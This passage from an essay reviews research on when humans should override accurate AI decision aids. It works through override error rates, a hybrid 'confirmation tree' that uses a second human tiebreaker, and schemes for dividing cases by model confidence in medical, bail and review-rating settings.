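In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made no significant difference even though participants got feedback after every review. I give this result more weight than a comparison between different studies because the researchers assigned explanations at random. Feedback may well help people use an aid, but it's less clear that it makes explanations useful.

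### Are overrides now the larger problem?

*Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, draws on work by Tobias Rieger and colleagues to argue that highly accurate aids call for a different concern from the main one in early automation research, which was that people follow bad advice. If an aid outperforms experts, it is usually right when they disagree with it, so most of their corrections make the result worse.

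The article suggests that people override good aids because they want to contribute something, underestimate the aid, and trust human advice more than a machine's. The last reason doesn't fit Pearson and colleagues' face-judging experiment, where the source of the guidance made no measurable difference.

The claim that people underuse good aids has better support. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment in which 127 people did a detection task with and without an aid. They fell furthest short of the best possible use when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. In *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, Starke and Baber had 36 people look for financial fraud with an aid. Only those who believed the aid was 100% reliable systematically followed it. However, the experiment had only about nine people per group, and following a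 90% reliable aid every time isn't always sensible.

*Beyond AI advice* allows a rough count of both kinds of mistake. Its ten datasets cover skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes, news headlines, online reviews and rearrest. When advice contradicted their first judgement, people adopted it in 34% of cases where it was right and resisted it in 80% where it was wrong. (The researchers had to infer these rates in four datasets, where different people judged with and without advice.) Out of 1,000 average cases, this gives:

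| Advice that contradicted the person | Cases | Adopted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 210 | 71 | 139 |
| Wrong | 130 | 26 | 104 |

Per 1,000 decisions, people lost 139 right answers by rejecting good advice and only 26 by following bad advice, which supports the argument about overrides. But the overrides also blocked 104 of the aid's mistakes, so the net result was 35 more errors than if people had accepted all the advice. If the mistakes the overrides blocked were on average a third more harmful than the mistakes they added, the overrides did no net harm.

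The balance shifts quickly as the aid improves. Suppose the doctor from the worked example keeps rejecting advice at the same rates:

| Aid's accuracy | Right advice rejected, per 1,000 cases | Wrong advice rejected, per 1,000 cases | How much worse the blocked errors must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 144 | 78 | 1.8 times |
| 95% | 157 | 30 | 5 times |
| 99% | 163 | 6 | 27 times |

Whether a ratio of 27 is acceptable depends on what an override does. If the aid says "no cancer" and the doctor orders another scan, she may cause 27 unnecessary scans for each cancer she catches, and many patients would accept that. If she wrongly dismisses the aid's warning and sends the patient home, she misses a cancer. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that keeping a person involved may be worthwhile, despite lower average accuracy, if that person prevents rare but very serious errors. A hospital could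 therefore let doctors add tests freely but ask them to get a second opinion before dismissing a warning.

In the table, the doctor blocks 80% of the wrong advice that contradicts her, which is probably too high. That rate comes from aids that were wrong about a quarter of the time, and people probably check less as aids improve.

### Asking a second person instead

*Beyond AI advice* proposes a hybrid confirmation tree, in which nobody has to decide whether to trust the model. A person judges the case without seeing the model's answer, and the model produces its answer separately. If the two answers agree, that answer stands. If they differ, a second person judges the case, also without advice, and that person's answer is final.

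With two possible answers, this gives the same result as a majority vote between two people and the model, but the second person is needed only when the first two votes differ. If all errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is

tree accuracy = p_H·p_AI + p_H²(1 − p_AI) + p_H(1 − p_H)·p_AI

With the tree, two doctors who are each right 75% of the time would reach 88.9% accuracy, compared with 87% for the model alone and 80% for one doctor who sees its advice. In general, the tree beats the model when the square of each person's odds of being right exceeds the model's odds. These doctors' odds are 3 to 1, so the tree would beat any model with odds below 9 to 1, or 90% accuracy.

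The researchers tested the idea on the ten datasets, which contain over 41,000 human decisions. They took judgements that people had made without advice, formed every possible pair of people for each case, and calculated the decision the tree would have produced. The tree did better than people with advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled advantage was 4.45 points, compared with a simple average of about 3.4, probably because the rearrest data, where the tree did well, make up more than half of the cases.

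The tree also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons with people who received explanations as well as advice. It did worse in three, all involving Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, where a second person was only slightly more accurate than chance.

When the model was wrong, however, the tree did 11.9 points worse than people with advice. When the first person was right and the model wrong, the second person sided with the first only 47% of the time. The datasets imply that people were right in about 69% of cases overall, so the lower figure is another sign of shared errors. Someone who sees the advice after forming an opinion has an advantage here, because being reluctant to change their mind helps them keep a right answer.

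The tree still performed better overall because the model was right 77% of the time, and in those cases the tree did 10.4 points better. The tree prevented about three errors for each one it added, so advice would be the better choice only if the added errors were more than about three times as harmful as the prevented ones.

The comparison also favours the tree because the tree uses more labour. It needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, while the advised person always worked alone. Some of its advantage may come from that extra opinion, and the study did not test what would happen if advised people could also call in a colleague. The tree would save work in a clinic where two radiologists already read every mammogram, but a court with one judge per hearing would need more judges to use it, and probably a change in the law.

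The tree's results depend heavily on who the second person is. In the five datasets that tracked the same people with and without advice, the weakest third did 17 points better in the tree than with advice when a top performer broke the ties, but a point worse when another weak performer broke them. A hospital could let junior doctors judge first and save its best specialists for the disagreements.

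No one in these datasets made decisions as part of a tree. A tiebreaker would know that the case had already caused a disagreement, which might make her more careful or lead her to guess. The first doctor might take less care because she expects someone else to catch her mistakes. A trial would be needed to show whether the advantage remains when people work this way.

One benefit that doesn't depend on the simulation is that someone can always defend the final answer with their own reasons, because at least one person reached it without the model's influence. This makes the model's opacity much less of a problem for the doctor, who never has to interpret its output. People also stay in practice because they still judge cases unaided.

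### Dividing the cases

The tree needs a person for every case. An organisation could save more work by letting the model decide the cases in which it is confident and leaving the rest to people. In-Mind recommends a version that also accounts for how well a particular user handles that kind of case, but gives no trial results for it.

The beer reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment show how this might work. The model was right on 24 of the 25 reviews where its confidence was highest. Suppose it had decided those alone and people had judged the other 25 without advice. At their usual accuracy of 82%, people would have got 20 or 21 right, bringing the combined accuracy to 89%. That matches the accuracy people achieved with the model's advice on every review, but they would have judged half as many reviews. If people were right on only 75% of the low-confidence reviews, which may be harder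 for them too, the combined accuracy would be 85.5%.

There is little direct evidence on dividing work between people and AI, as only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned them separate parts of the task in advance. On average, the combination did better than either alone by 0.22, but the interval runs from −0.42 to +0.87. *AutoAnalysis* also found better results where people and AI divided the work. That comparison was exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors tested. Many of its experiments also divided a task into parts, which is different from dividing a set of cases.

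A theoretical model by Amin and colleagues also supports dividing cases between a person and an AI rather than having them work on each case together. If the two have mostly the same information and the person double-counts it, having the AI assist the person is never the best option. As the AI improves, the best policy switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone.

If a model sends a radiologist only the scans it couldn't settle, she will make more mistakes per scan than before, even if she is as skilled as ever, and her employer could mistake this for poor work. She also sees fewer ordinary scans, which may weaken her sense of what is normal. She can fairly be held responsible for her own decisions, but not for a cancer on a scan that the model never sent her.

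The confident cases pose a different risk because no doctor reviews them. An error rate of one in 25, as in the beer reviews, would mean 400 unnoticed errors in 10,000 automated decisions. A stricter cut-off would reduce that number if the confidence scores are reliable, but a model can assign high confidence to wrong answers on images from a new scanner. The hospital could send a random sample of confident cases to doctors who haven't seen the model's answers, then compare their answers with the model's.

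Such checks are harder in bail cases. If a model automatically jailed everyone it was confident about, no later outcome could show it was wrong. Automatic release for the lowest-risk defendants would at least produce outcomes the court could monitor, and a judge would still hear every case that might end in jail.

The usual objection to automation is that someone must be responsible. *Beyond AI advice* gives this as a reason to keep people involved, since a court can hold an expert accountable but not an algorithm. In *Reliability or Ethics*, Söffker and Shyshova ask whether such reasons justify giving an unreliable person authority over a more reliable system.

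If decisions are automated, responsibility could instead fall on the organisation that chose the model and set the cut-off. That would be more honest in some cases, because those choices determine how many errors occur. But it would not satisfy a patient or defendant who wants a person to consider her circumstances. A right to request human review would help, provided the reviewer judges the case before seeing the model's decision.
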